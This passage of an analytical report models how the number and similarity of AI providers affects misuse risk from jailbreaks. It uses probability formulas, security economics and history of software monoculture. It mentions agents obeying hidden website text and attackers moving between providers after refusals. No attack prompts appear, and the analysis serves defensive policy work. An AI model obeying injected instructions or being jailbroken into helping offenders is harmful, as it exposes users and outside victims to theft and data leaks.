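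Reputation gives providers another reason to spend on defence. Arce's *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* describes how the computer worms Nimda (2001) and Blaster (2003) damaged Microsoft's reputation for security, while sellers of rival systems advertised theirs as safer. In October 2003 Microsoft began publishing security fixes on a set day each month. But the worms hit Microsoft's own customers, who could protect themselves by switching to another system. A company broken into with the help of Claude or ChatGPT can't punish the provider by leaving if it was never a customer.

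The public also has to find out which model the offender used, and that is hard when the offender bought access through a reseller like Kriminal. Governments can impose a much larger loss on a provider than bad publicity does. After the shutdown of Claude Fable 5, every provider of a leading model has reason to fear that a published jailbreak could interrupt its sales.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm to others, has a large effect even when it is partial. If the company in the example had to pay a fifth of others' losses, its own loss from a breach would rise from $50 million to $240 million. It would then spend $4.7 million on defence instead of $1.84 million, and society's expected loss would fall from $36.8 million to $7.7 million. That is more than four fifths of the improvement that full liability would bring. But the calculation assumes that blocked attackers give up. If they don't,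 a provider can argue in court that the attacker would have found help elsewhere, and may well be right.

### What models of competition predict

If customers prefer secure products, competition should reward the companies that provide them. Daniel Arce, an economist at the University of Texas at Dallas, has developed this idea in several papers about computer platforms such as Windows and Mac.

In the first, which appeared in a journal in 2018, users want to be on the platform that most others use, but they lose the benefit if an attack succeeds. Attackers also prefer the platform with more users. Arce, in *Malware and Market Share*, derives this division of the market:

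*users of platform 1 ÷ users of platform 2 = √(vulnerability of platform 2 ÷ vulnerability of platform 1)*

Vulnerability here is the chance that an attack succeeds. If attacks succeed 10 percent of the time on the first platform and 40 percent on the second, the first has twice as many users as the second. To have four times as many, it would have to reduce its vulnerability to 2.5 percent. A market leader therefore has to keep investing heavily to extend its lead.

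Marc Jegers and Leo Van Hove objected in 2020 to how Arce measured network benefits, the advantages that users get from each other. Arce divided a platform's share of users by its rival's share. By this measure, each user's benefit is 9 on a platform with 90 percent of users and 99 on one with 99 percent, an elevenfold increase that is hard to believe.

This objection does not affect the square-root formula, because the formula is derived only from attackers' gains. It gives the division of users at which attackers gain equally from either platform. Arce notes in *Cybersecurity and Platform Competition* that the formula holds whatever form the users' network benefits take.

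A more important assumption in the 2018 model is that the attackers' expected gain rises with the square of a platform's share. If the gain rose in proportion to the share, the formula would have no square root, and the first platform in the example would have four times as many users as the second instead of twice as many. The formula also doesn't depend on what users want, so it is weak evidence that customers reward security. Applied to the success rates in the agent competition, the formula would give Claude Opus 4.5 about four times as many users as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Price, quality and the products that an assistant comes with surely matter more than those success rates.

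In Arce's 2026 paper, the platforms also choose their security. He concludes that when one platform improves its defences, the other follows, and the market doesn't split into a secure product and an insecure one. The size of the response depends on market share. If the two platforms have equal shares of users and attackers, each has to match the other's improvement point for point. If one has 80 percent of both, it needs to improve by only 1 point when its smaller rival improves by 16.

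These figures measure how much a platform has to improve to keep its product equally attractive to users. They don't show whether the improvement would pay for itself, because the platform's own profit in Arce's model doesn't depend on the rival's security. Arce also assumes that a platform would rather pay for defence than suffer a successful attack. That is reasonable for a platform whose own users are the victims, but less certain for an AI provider when somebody uses its model to rob a stranger.

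De Cornière and Taylor (2024), in *A Model of Information Security and Competition*, find, however, that companies that compete on price have a reason to hold back on security. In their model, attackers prefer large companies, so customers who understand the danger hesitate to join the company that everyone else is joining. Their hesitation makes price cuts less effective and keeps prices up. Better security would remove that hesitation and intensify the price competition that both companies want to avoid.

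In one illustrative example from the paper, where half the customers are aware of the risk, society does best if companies fix 60 percent of their weaknesses. Two competing companies fix only 37 percent and suffer about 2.5 times as many successful attacks. Educating customers makes the shortfall worse, with the share fixed falling from 40 percent when no customers understand the risk to 33 percent when all do.

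Companies funded by advertising, by contrast, can't compete on price, so they can use better security to win informed customers from a rival, and may even spend too much on it. Some AI companies sell subscriptions and others give access away, so their incentives to spend on security may differ even if their models are equally good.

### Few large providers or many small ones

De Cornière and Taylor find that security does not consistently rise or fall as the number of companies grows. A monopolist that serves the whole market chooses the level of security that is best for society, because customers will pay more for a product that is less likely to harm them. Adding a second company makes security worse because the companies then fear a price war. Adding a third improves it again, since each company's security then has less effect on its rivals' prices. With three companies, security is higher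 when market shares are equal than when one or two companies dominate.

In *Cyber security and ransomware in financial markets*, Ahnert, Brolley and colleagues (2022) find that the number of competing platforms, such as banks and exchanges, does not affect security in their basic model. A platform that holds more of its clients' money attracts more attacks, but it also earns more fees and so has more reason to protect them. These two effects cancel out, so a monopolist provides the same security, though it charges higher fees.

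If the model is changed so that attackers have a fixed budget, or so that each further improvement in security costs more than the last, adding competing platforms may reduce the chance that an attack succeeds. AI providers probably meet the second condition. Ahnert and colleagues also find that platforms spend too little on security when clients can't observe it, and people choosing an AI assistant usually can't.

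Attackers may affect how concentrated a market becomes. Arce's 2026 paper describes a model by Garcia, Sun and Shen in which this effect depends on how strongly attackers prefer large platforms. If the preference is weak, the leading platform can protect its position by spending more on security, but if it is strong, defence becomes so expensive for the leader that smaller platforms catch up with lower prices and better security.

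The few measurements of how competition affects security are inconclusive. De Cornière and Taylor cite one study of software markets in which companies facing more competition published security fixes sooner, and another that found the reverse.

### When the victims are not customers

These predictions about competition assume that attacks harm customers and that those customers can switch providers. The predictions fit many-target attacks on AI agents reasonably well. Someone who loses money because an assistant obeyed hidden text on a website has good reason to choose another assistant, and a provider that prevents such thefts can advertise that it does.

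They apply poorly to misuse. The Mexican taxpayers whose records leaked were not customers who could cancel a subscription. In such cases the customer is the offender, who would prefer weaker safeguards, and honest customers notice safeguards mainly when the model refuses their requests. Competition for customers may therefore push providers towards fewer refusals and less protection.

Under De Cornière and Taylor's formulas, with the same illustrative values but all the harm beyond the company's own loss falling on outsiders, two companies that compete on price fix 40 percent of their weaknesses, however large the outside harm is. The best level for society is 60 percent if that harm is as large as the customers' loss was before, and 86 percent if it is ten times as large.

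The two favourable results disappear as well. Advertising-funded companies no longer have informed customers to win over, so they have no reason to overspend. A monopolist can't charge more for protecting people who don't buy its product. Its one remaining advantage is that a blocked attacker has no rival model to try, which matters a lot in any-one misuse. De Cornière and Taylor leave this out because they assume that better security at one company doesn't send attackers to its direct competitor. That assumption may be roughly right for stolen customer data, since attackers can choose from many industries, but it fits AI less well because an attacker who wants a capable model has only a few to choose from.

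Events in 2026 look more like the case of outside victims than like Arce's matching investments. FAR.AI found that two leading models were cheap to break and the other two were far more expensive. Anthropic and OpenAI, which made the stronger pair, were also the only developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks.

This evidence covers providers' results and habits, not their budgets, and they don't seem to publish comparable spending figures. Some of the gap may come from differences in skill or priorities. But if customers were punishing weak safeguards against misuse, the weaker companies should have been under strong pressure to catch up.

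Publicity may supply some of that pressure. Arce's paper on platform competition describes a model by Liao and Chen in which online companies first invest in security to survive. Once enough have done so, the rest start to free-ride and spend more only when an outsider publishes their particular weaknesses. A public table of jailbreak prices does something similar for AI, but it will change a provider's spending only if business customers, investors or governments read it and make a poor result expensive for the provider.

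## Calculating whether diversity raises or lowers misuse risk

Publicity, liability and competition may make each model harder to break, but whether the public is safer with five such models or with one depends on how many models an attacker has the resources to try and how often the models fail together.

Suppose five hosted models are equally good at a harmful task, and an attacker needs the help of only one. The attacker has $15,000 and must spend $10,000 of it on the set-up cost *F*. A tailored attempt on any one model has a *p* = 10 percent chance of working. These inputs are illustrative, and an analyst would replace them with estimates for a particular task and attacker. For now, assume that one attempt shows whether the attacker's toolkit can break a model, so repeating a failed attempt is pointless.

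### From one attempt to five

The money left after the set-up cost, divided by *a* and rounded down, gives the number of models the attacker can try, up to all *n* of them. If the attacker tries *m* models and they fail independently, the chance that at least one yields is

*1 − (1 − p)<sup>m</sup>*

If tailoring costs $5,000, the attacker can try only one model and succeeds 10 percent of the time, no matter how many models the market offers. If it costs $100, the attacker can try all five for $10,500. The chance that all five resist the attack is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 percent, so the attacker succeeds 41 percent of the time. But if the five models have identical weaknesses, they either all resist or all fail, and the attacker's chance of success stays at 10 percent.

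| Cost of tailoring (*a*) | Models the attacker can try | Chance of success, identical weaknesses | Chance of success, independent weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| $1,500 | 3 | 10% | 27% |
| $1,000 | 5 | 10% | 41% |
| $100 | 5 | 10% | 41% |

Cheap tailoring therefore turns diversity from neutral to harmful in any-one misuse. Once *a* has fallen to $1,000, a further drop saves the attacker money but doesn't improve the odds, because the attacker can already try all five models. An attacker with $35,000 can try all five and get the same odds even when tailoring costs $5,000 per model, so expensive tailoring protects better against petty criminals than against governments.

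With 20 independent models and cheap tailoring, the chance rises to 88 percent. The value of *n* has little to do with market share. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that three companies supplied 88 percent of the market for business access to language models in late 2025, but an attacker can just as well use a model from the other 12 percent if it is good enough.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calculates risk from the chance of success, the number of attackers, the number of attempts they make and the damage per attack. In its tentative estimates for nine kinds of cyberattack, AI increased the risk through all four factors, and none of them dominated.

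Diversity can also increase the number of attackers, because better odds make more attacks worthwhile. If tailoring an attack to a model costs $100, an attempt on one common design costs $10,100 and succeeds one time in ten, so it pays only if success is worth more than $101,000. With five independent models, an attacker who tries them in turn and stops at the first success breaks even if success is worth about $25,400.

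On the other hand, some attackers will try only one model. If a share *s* of them go on to the others after a failure, the average chance of success is

*p + s × (chance that at least one model yields − p)*

If 20 percent switch, the average is 16 percent, and if 60 percent switch, it is 29 percent. If nobody switches, the average stays at 10 percent and diversity makes no difference.

### Models that partly fail together

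Real models are neither identical nor independent. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that with chance *r* one result applies to all the models, and otherwise each gets its own. The chance that at least one yields is then

*r·p + (1 − r) × (1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>)*

At *r* = 0.5, this is 0.5 × 10 percent plus 0.5 × 41 percent, or 25 percent. The transfer evidence on three hosted models suggested that *r* is between 0 and about 0.75, which gives a range from 41 percent down to 18 percent. Correlation also limits how much adding models can raise the chance, which at *r* = 0.5 can't exceed 55 percent however many models there are.

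Reliability engineers make nearly the same calculation for backup systems. Their beta factor is the share of failures that have a common cause. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies this idea to AI systems that check other AI systems, and cites a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.44 and a beta factor of about 0.46. The expected range for diverse electronic equipment in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, is 0.005 to 0.05.

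An overlap of 0.46 would dismay an engineer, since a backup is useless if it fails along with the main system. But in any-one misuse, where the attacker needs to get past only one model, overlap helps the public by lowering the attacker's chance of success. That chance would be 27 percent if the five models' safeguard failures overlapped as much as the judges' errors did, and about 40 percent with the lower overlap that the standard gives for good equipment.

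Counting nine overlapping models as two, though, understates the attacker's chance of success. Two independent models give the attacker a 19 percent chance, but nine models with an *r* of 0.44 give 39 percent, nearly as much as five independent ones. Correlation weakens a vote more than it weakens an attack, because the attacker needs only one model to differ from the rest.

An average *r* can also be misleading when models come in families. Suppose three of the five models share one base model, the other two share another, and models with the same base always fail together. Four of the ten possible pairs match, so the average *r* is 0.4 and the formula gives 29 percent. But the attacker has only two separate chances, which give 19 percent, so in such a market it is better to count families than models.

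Failures that every model shares may be more common than correlations between pairs of models would predict. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 67 models tested got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2 percent. A standard one-parameter correlation model fitted to pairs predicted 2.1 percent. These are wrong answers rather than broken safeguards, and the margin of error is wide because there were only 17 such problems. Still, an analyst who has results for every model should count the attacks that broke at least one of them rather than estimate that number from *r*.

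Part of any measured correlation comes from some tasks being harder than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested several safeguards on one model, 71 percent of the association between the safeguards' failures came from how hard it was to get each request answered without any safeguard. If the same held across models, an *r* of 0.54 for all tasks together would fall to about 0.16 for a single task. With *p* still at 10 percent, the attacker's chance of success would rise from 24 to 36 percent.

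### The same average with a different spread

The expected number of models that the attacker could break is *n × p*, or 0.5, however strongly the models' failures are correlated. Only the spread around that average changes:

| Models the attacker could break | Identical (*r* = 1) | Half shared (*r* = 0.5) | Independent (*r* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 74.5% | 59% |
| One | 0% | 16.4% | 32.8% |
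| Two to four | 0% | 4.1% | 8.1% |
| All five | 10% | 5.0% | 0.001% |
| **Average number** | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

Identical models are safer against any-one misuse (the first row), but independent models are much safer against a simultaneous failure (the row for all five). *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which is about financial regulation, warns that an exploited flaw in a widely used model would simultaneously affect every firm that relies on it.

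Layered defence also works better when the layers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that ten safety techniques are no better than one if they always fail together.

### How much stronger different models have to be

Five independent models can be as safe as one common design if each is harder to break. To match a common design that yields with chance *p*, each of *n* independent models has to yield with a chance of no more than

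*1 − (1 − p)<sup>1/n</sup>*

For five models and a *p* of 10 percent, each model's failure rate has to fall to about 2.1 percent, which means stopping almost four fifths of the attacks that would break the common design. With 20 models, it has to fall to 0.5 percent. Some overlap makes the condition easier to meet. At an *r* of 0.5, five models only need to get down to 3.5 percent.

### Unequal prices and abilities

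If models differ in strength but fail independently, the chance that an attacker succeeds against at least one is 1 minus the product of each model's chance of resisting. Suppose the attacker has a 2 percent chance against each of four models and a 50 percent chance against a fifth. The chance of succeeding against at least one is then 54 percent. Withdrawing the weak model would reduce it to 8 percent, while withdrawing all four strong ones would reduce it only to 50 percent.

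The average chance of breaking one of these five models is 11.6 percent. If every model had that same chance of being broken, the attacker would break at least one 46 percent of the time instead of 54 percent. For a given average, uneven protection always makes it more likely that at least one model is broken, provided the attacks succeed or fail independently.

FAR.AI's prices are uneven in this way. Without Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lowest price of a chemical jailbreak would rise from $102 to over $14,200. For biology jailbreaks, every model's price was above $14,200, so these two models add much less risk there.

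Beginners and experts seem to do best against the same models and in the same domains. Timm and colleagues compared the success rates of random and expert-made jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini in each of the five domains, and found a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of rates. Experts still have a higher *p* in almost every case.

Differences in ability lower the attacker's chance of success, because a model that can't do the task doesn't count towards *n*. If only one of the five models is capable enough, that chance is 10 percent.

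Partial ability calls for an estimate of harm as well as of success. Suppose the best model would enable the full harm and each of the other four only a fifth of it. An attacker who tries the best model first, and then the others, still breaks at least one 41 percent of the time. But the expected harm is

*0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.344 × 0.2*

or 16 percent of the full amount, where 0.344 is the chance that at least one of the other four yields. That is well below the 41 percent for five equally capable models, but above the 10 percent for the best model alone.

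### Pooled and divided defence budgets

The example uses the same *p* for the common design and the five separate ones, but a single provider with the whole industry's defence budget might build something stronger. Suppose that doubling the spending on a model halves the chance of breaking it, and that spending $10 million reduces the chance to 10 percent. If five providers spend $10 million each, the attacker has a 41 percent chance of breaking at least one model, compared with 2 percent if one provider spends the whole $50 million on a single model.

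To match that 2 percent, each of the five providers would have to cut its own chance to 0.4 percent. That would cost $248 million each, or $1.24 billion in all, about 25 times the cost of the common design. The total cost grows roughly with the square of the number of providers, because five providers duplicate the work and each must also be about five times as hard to break.

The assumption about spending favours the large budget. If doubling the money stopped only a tenth of the remaining successful attacks, raising spending from $10 million to $50 million would reduce the chance from 10 to 7.8 percent, and pooling would make little difference. Providers that publish their methods get some of the benefits of pooling without merging. A monopolist might also spend only $10 million and keep the savings.

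Competition may also shrink the divided budgets. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer risks losing market share to a less cautious one if it delays a release for more testing. If this pressure led each of the five providers to halve its spending, *p* would rise to 20 percent and the attacker's chance to 67 percent.

### Getting caught between attempts

Now suppose success is partly luck, so each new attempt on the same model has an independent 10 percent chance of working. After each failure, the provider has a 20 percent chance of detecting the attacker and banning them for good. By the earlier formula for breaking one layer before detection, an attacker who keeps trying has a 0.1 ÷ 0.28, or about 36 percent, chance of breaking a single model.

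If five providers don't share information, an attacker banned by one can start again at another, and the chance of breaking at least one model rises to 89 percent. The attacker makes fewer than four attempts per provider on average, so at $100 an attempt, the remaining $5,000 is usually more than enough to try all five. If a ban by one provider applied at all five, the chance would fall back to 36 percent, however many models there were.

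The number of providers matters here because attackers can be detected. Without detection, a patient attacker would eventually break a model even if it were the only one available, and having more models would only save the attacker time.

### When an open-weight model can do the job

If an attacker can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model that performs a task as well as the hosted models, the attacker succeeds whatever the hosted providers do. Having five hosted designs instead of one then doesn't change the misuse risk for that task.

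The analyst often won't be sure whether the open-weight model is good enough. If there is an 80 percent chance that it is, the attacker succeeds 82 percent of the time when the hosted models share one design and 88 percent when they have five. The gap shrinks from 31 percentage points to 6.

Hosted models may still matter to attackers who can run a model of equal quality themselves. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* points out that a provider may run the same model on better hardware or connect it to private tools. In its example, breaking into the provider's service gives the attacker about 100 times as much effective computing power per hour, so a private copy may be too slow for an attacker in a hurry.

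### Conditions under which diversity matters

The table compares a single shared design with several different ones. Unless otherwise noted, the attacker needs to succeed against only one model, tailoring an attack costs $100, and attacks on each model succeed 10 percent of the time.

| Condition | Effect of diversity on risk | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can afford only one tailored attempt | None | 10% either way |
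| Weaknesses are independent | Raises it | 10% → 41% |
| Half of outcomes are shared | Raises it less | 10% → 25% |
| Refused attackers never try another model | None on average | 10% either way |
| Only one model is capable enough | None | 10% either way |
| Each different model yields only 1% of the time | Lowers it | 10% → 5% |
| One provider would spend the pooled budget | Raises it further | 2% → 41% |
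| Attackers can retry, and bans apply at one provider | Raises it | 36% → 89% |
| Attackers can retry, and bans apply everywhere | None | 36% either way |
| A free open-weight model does the job equally well | None | 100% either way |
| Many-target attack, expensive tailoring | Lowers it | The attack may stop being profitable |
| Many-target attack, cheap tailoring | Average almost unchanged, total failure much rarer | All five fall: 10% → 0.001% |
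| Five layers on one model | Lowers it | 10% → 0.001% |

When an attacker needs to break only one model, diversity lowers the risk only if the different models are much harder to break than the common design would have been. That could happen if the market would otherwise settle on a badly protected model. For example, if five models each have an independent 10 percent chance of being broken, the attacker has about a 41 percent chance of breaking at least one, compared with 50 percent for a single model that can be broken half the time.

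### What published models say

Nobody seems to have published this calculation for AI misuse, though several researchers have modelled parts of it. Jones and colleagues' work on combining models comes close. An attacker who combines different models may succeed without breaking any of them, so the 41 percent in the example could be too low.

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures shared weaknesses by finding the smallest number of attacks that together break a chosen share of a group of models, then dividing that number by the size of the group. For breaking all of a group of five models, the score is 0.2 if one attack works on every model and 1 if each model needs its own attack.

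Researchers measured how many attacks it took to break every model in several groups of open models, before and after training the models on the answers of a common teacher model. The most varied group, with eight models, took an average of 5.4 attacks before this training, 4.1 after training on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and 3.8 after further training on answers from a Claude model. For a group of six, mostly from the Qwen family, the average fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7. These are upper estimates, because the search may miss a smaller set of attacks that would break every model.

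Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues treat a low score as a danger, which is right for many-target attacks. At $5,000 per attack, the drop from 5.4 to 3.8 would save an attacker trying to break all eight models about $8,000. In any-one misuse, a low score can mean lower risk if the individual models are no easier to break. That condition roughly held in an experiment with handwritten-digit classifiers, where training on a common teacher made weaknesses overlap more but hardly changed how often attacks on individual models succeeded.

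The language models did become easier to break. In a group of ten small models, the score for breaking 85 percent of the group fell by 15 percent, and the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3 percent. A 5.3 percent fall in each model's robustness in the five-model example would raise *p* from 10 to almost 15 percent. *r* would then have to rise from 0 to about 0.35 to keep the attacker's overall chance at 41 percent.

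*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the any-one formula in a different setting, where well-meaning people can each take a risky step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. The more people there are, the likelier it is that at least one misjudges the risk and goes ahead. In one of the paper's examples, the chance is about 50 percent with four people. The same formula gives 58 percent with five.

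Bostrom and colleagues conclude that the larger the group, the stronger the evidence each person should demand before acting, much as each provider needs a lower *p* when there are more models. But the people in their analysis make honest mistakes that nobody is trying to cause, whereas an attacker goes from provider to provider looking for a mistake.

Economists have studied monoculture mainly in hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or with a common algorithm that is more accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that both firms may rationally choose the algorithm even though they would hire better people overall if both used their staff.

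The proof needs two conditions. One is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on a list must on average be better than the second. The other is that the firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Some common models of ranking errors meet both conditions, but others don't. In one exception monoculture has no effect, and in another a firm does better by sharing its rival's ranking.

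The result comes from the second hire. A firm that uses the same list as its rival has to take the next name on it, along with any errors in the list, while a firm with its own list gets an independent judgement. Similarly, an attacker who has failed on one model has another 10 percent chance of success on an independent model but no chance on a copy. Both calculations therefore find that independent judgements help whoever can use more than one of them, which is the employer in hiring and the attacker in any-one misuse.

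For this reason, Kleinberg and Raghavan's result does not count against shared safeguards. If every provider adopted the same excellent filter, *p* would fall and *r* would rise, and both changes would reduce any-one misuse. The losses in their examples were also small, about 4 percent in one and less than 1 percent in another. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models, though it leaves open how large the loss can be in other models of monoculture.

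Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, extend the analysis to many firms. They find that sending more applications doesn't improve an applicant's chance of getting a job when all firms share one evaluation, but does when firms evaluate independently, just as trying more models helps an attacker.

Yet Peng and Garg also find that with many firms, independent evaluation selects almost exactly the best applicants, provided that very large errors are rare enough. This works because the number of jobs is fixed, so when applicants get several independent chances, firms have to raise their standards to avoid accepting more people than they have places for. If firms could hire 10 percent of a group of equally good applicants, and everyone applied to five firms, each firm could accept only 2.1 percent. That is also the break-even figure for five independent models, but AI providers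 have no fixed number of places to fill, so they don't have to become stricter when a sixth model comes on the market.

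## Checking the estimate against experience with software monoculture

AI providers have dealt with jailbreaks for only a few years, but computer security specialists have debated software monoculture for more than two decades, with evidence from worms, experiments and outages. This evidence helps to check two parts of the estimate: how often different systems fail together, and how much harm one weak system does.

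### The case against Windows

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. In August 2003 the Blaster worm used a flaw in Windows to infect more than 1.4 million systems in less than a month, according to *Risks of Monoculture* in Communications of the ACM. The following month, seven security specialists published a report on the danger of running nearly every personal computer on one company's software.

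*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) cited an estimate that Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because the next computer was very likely to be running the same software. The paper called this cascade failure. Spare computers protect a business against random faults, but they don't help if they have the same flaw and the worm can reach them too. Protecting against a cascade requires using different systems, much as a farmer who plants several crops won't lose them all to one blight.

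The report also argued that Windows was unusually insecure. It estimated that Microsoft's operating systems contained four to six times as much code as their competitors. If complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, and flaws grow with complexity, Windows would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws. This figure comes from a rule of thumb rather than a count. Having so many flaws would give Windows a high *p*, and replacing it with a better system would help even if everyone then used the replacement. The danger of a cascade would remain, however, because it comes from a high *r*.

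Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run more than half the computers in a critical industry or a government, so that a worm that attacked only Windows could reach at most half of them. But attackers were already combining methods in a single worm, and Nimda could spread in five ways. Preparing an attack for two operating systems would cost *F + 2a* instead of *F + a*, so the limit would offer much less protection if *a*, the cost of adapting the attack to each system, was low.

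A trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft's monopoly published the report. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (Hernandez-Castro and Rossman, 2018) recounts that Geer's employer, a supplier to Microsoft, fired him over it.

### Second thoughts

In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Bruce Schneier revisited the argument seven years after helping write the report. He still thought monoculture was dangerous, but he now saw three flaws in the case against it.

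Computers with the same operating system differ in many other ways. The Storm worm infected between one and ten million computers out of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1 percent. The others had newer antivirus software, stricter firewalls or different settings. Businesses that use the same AI model may likewise give it different filters and permissions, so an attack won't necessarily work on all of them.

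Schneier also thought the report played down the cost of diversity. He argued that a company running two operating systems needs staff who understand both, and that one system set up by experts is far more secure than two set up by people with less expertise. The pooled defence budget in the five-model example has the same advantage.

His remaining objection was that two systems are hardly more diverse than one, and that an intruder can enter a mixed network through whichever system is weaker. The second point is the any-one formula applied to a company's network.

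Another column in Communications of the ACM listed four conditions for diversity to make a system more reliable. One component must be able to do the job if another fails, their failures must be independent, their designs must be fundamentally different, and they must work well together. The column argued that operating systems met none of these very well. If a country's tax system breaks down, for example, it doesn't help that another country's tax system runs on different software.

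An attacker who wants help from any one AI model is in a much better position, because any capable model can replace one that refuses, and the models don't have to work together. The only conditions then in doubt are whether the models are independent and differently designed, and the more they are, the better for the attacker.

### Attacks that diversity stops and attacks that it helps

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argued that the standard warning about monoculture is misleading because it ignores how attackers react. They had organised a workshop in October 2007 for the US Air Force, which planned to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. Fred Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports its conclusions, which depend on the weakness that the attacker exploits:

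| Kind of attack | Weakness exploited | Effect of diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration attack | A mistake in how somebody set up the computer | Helps the attacker |
| Technology attack | An error in the software itself | Hinders the attacker |
| Trust attack | One computer's trust in another | Helps the attacker |

A monoculture is safer against configuration attacks because experts can prepare one set-up carefully and copy it everywhere. If every computer is different, somebody is likely to misconfigure at least one. The same could happen with AI providers. If each of 20 providers had an independent 5 percent chance of leaving a serious gap in its filters or account checks, the chance of at least one gap would be 64 percent.

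Technology attacks are the ones that worried Geer and colleagues, since an error in a common program exposes every computer that runs it.

In a trust attack, the intruder breaks into one computer and uses it to attack others that trust it. A mixed group of computers gives the intruder more kinds of flaw to choose from, and one success may be enough to take over the whole group. Any-one misuse works the same way up to the break-in. Jailbreaking one model doesn't give the attacker access to the others, but the attacker doesn't need them.

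The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead with identical desktops and then add artificial diversity, which means randomly changing things like a program's memory layout without affecting what the program does. An attack written for one layout will usually crash a program that has a different layout after two to four instructions. A crash does less harm than a theft, but it still interrupts work, which may matter a great deal to an air force in combat.

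Artificial diversity is much better at stopping worms than at stopping an intruder who needs only one computer. Suppose each computer has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of having a layout on which the attack works. A worm that reaches a million computers infects only about 1,000. But an intruder who needs only one of 1,000 computers, and can try them all, has a 63 percent chance of getting in.

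The advice to adopt a monoculture was based on a belief that configuration attacks were the most common. The participants had no data on this, although they thought the National Security Agency probably did. They expected attackers to turn to technology and trust attacks once the easy configuration mistakes were gone, so the best amount of diversity could change as defences improved.

### Large providers as better defenders and bigger targets

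By 2020 Geer was giving more weight to the benefits of concentration. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) divides risk into three factors: the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds, and the damage if it does.

Concentration draws attacks towards the largest systems, which spares some smaller ones. It can also make each attack less likely to succeed, because a large company can afford specialists and sees more of what attackers are doing. Geer and colleagues cite a study in which commercial antivirus software stopped 62 percent of malicious programs on first contact and up to another 16.5 percent within a month. That performance depends partly on size, because a company with more users receives more samples of new attacks.

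But a large provider also has to withstand more attacks. Suppose a small firm faces ten independent attacks a year and has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one. Its chance of a breach that year is about 10 percent. A large provider that faces 1,000 attacks and has a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each one has a 63 percent chance of a breach. To match the small firm's 10 percent, it has to stop 99.99 percent of attacks, which means its failure rate per attack must be a hundredth of the small firm's. A breach at the large provider may also harm all its customers at once.

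Geer and colleagues chose their cases partly because good data were available, and they say the cases show how concentration can affect security, not how it always does. Their argument fits attacks on a provider's customers best.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run together, and the majority result becomes the output. The method relies on the versions making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

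The researchers asked students at two American universities to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to examine simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification, which the researchers had corrected after an earlier experiment, and agreed not to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same mistakes from every program. The researchers then ran the resulting 27 programs on the same million cases.

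Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right results more than 99.9 percent of the time. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have by chance, and in some cases eight failed on the same input.

A 2026 experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the test with AI coding agents from five companies. The agents wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, of which 21 failed the acceptance test. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the two experiments by counting the inputs, out of a million, on which at least two programs failed:

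| Experiment | Programs written | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 27 | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal (2026) | 23 | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python (2026) | 23 | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust (2026) | 23 | 6 | 424 |

The totals for the three languages are almost the same, so a few hundred difficult inputs probably caused most of the joint failures, whatever the language. Knight and Leveson had suspected something similar. When they asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly alike. The common specification is another possible cause, but according to The Shape of Code, no known published study has tested this.

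The students' result annoyed some supporters of N-version programming. Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work. The new experiment supports their main point, since the assumption of independence failed again with very different programmers.

When failures are rare, even a tiny correlation can produce ten times as many joint failures as there would be if programs failed independently. Suppose two programs each fail once in 1,000 tests. If their failures were independent, both would fail on the same test once in a million. If they fail together ten times as often, or once in 100,000, the correlation formula for yes-or-no data gives an *r* of only 0.009.

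Defenders also use several versions differently from how attackers use several models. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway control system that runs two separately written programs and turns the signals red if the programs disagree. Disagreement there leads to the safe outcome, but it helps an attacker, who needs only one model to comply when the others refuse.

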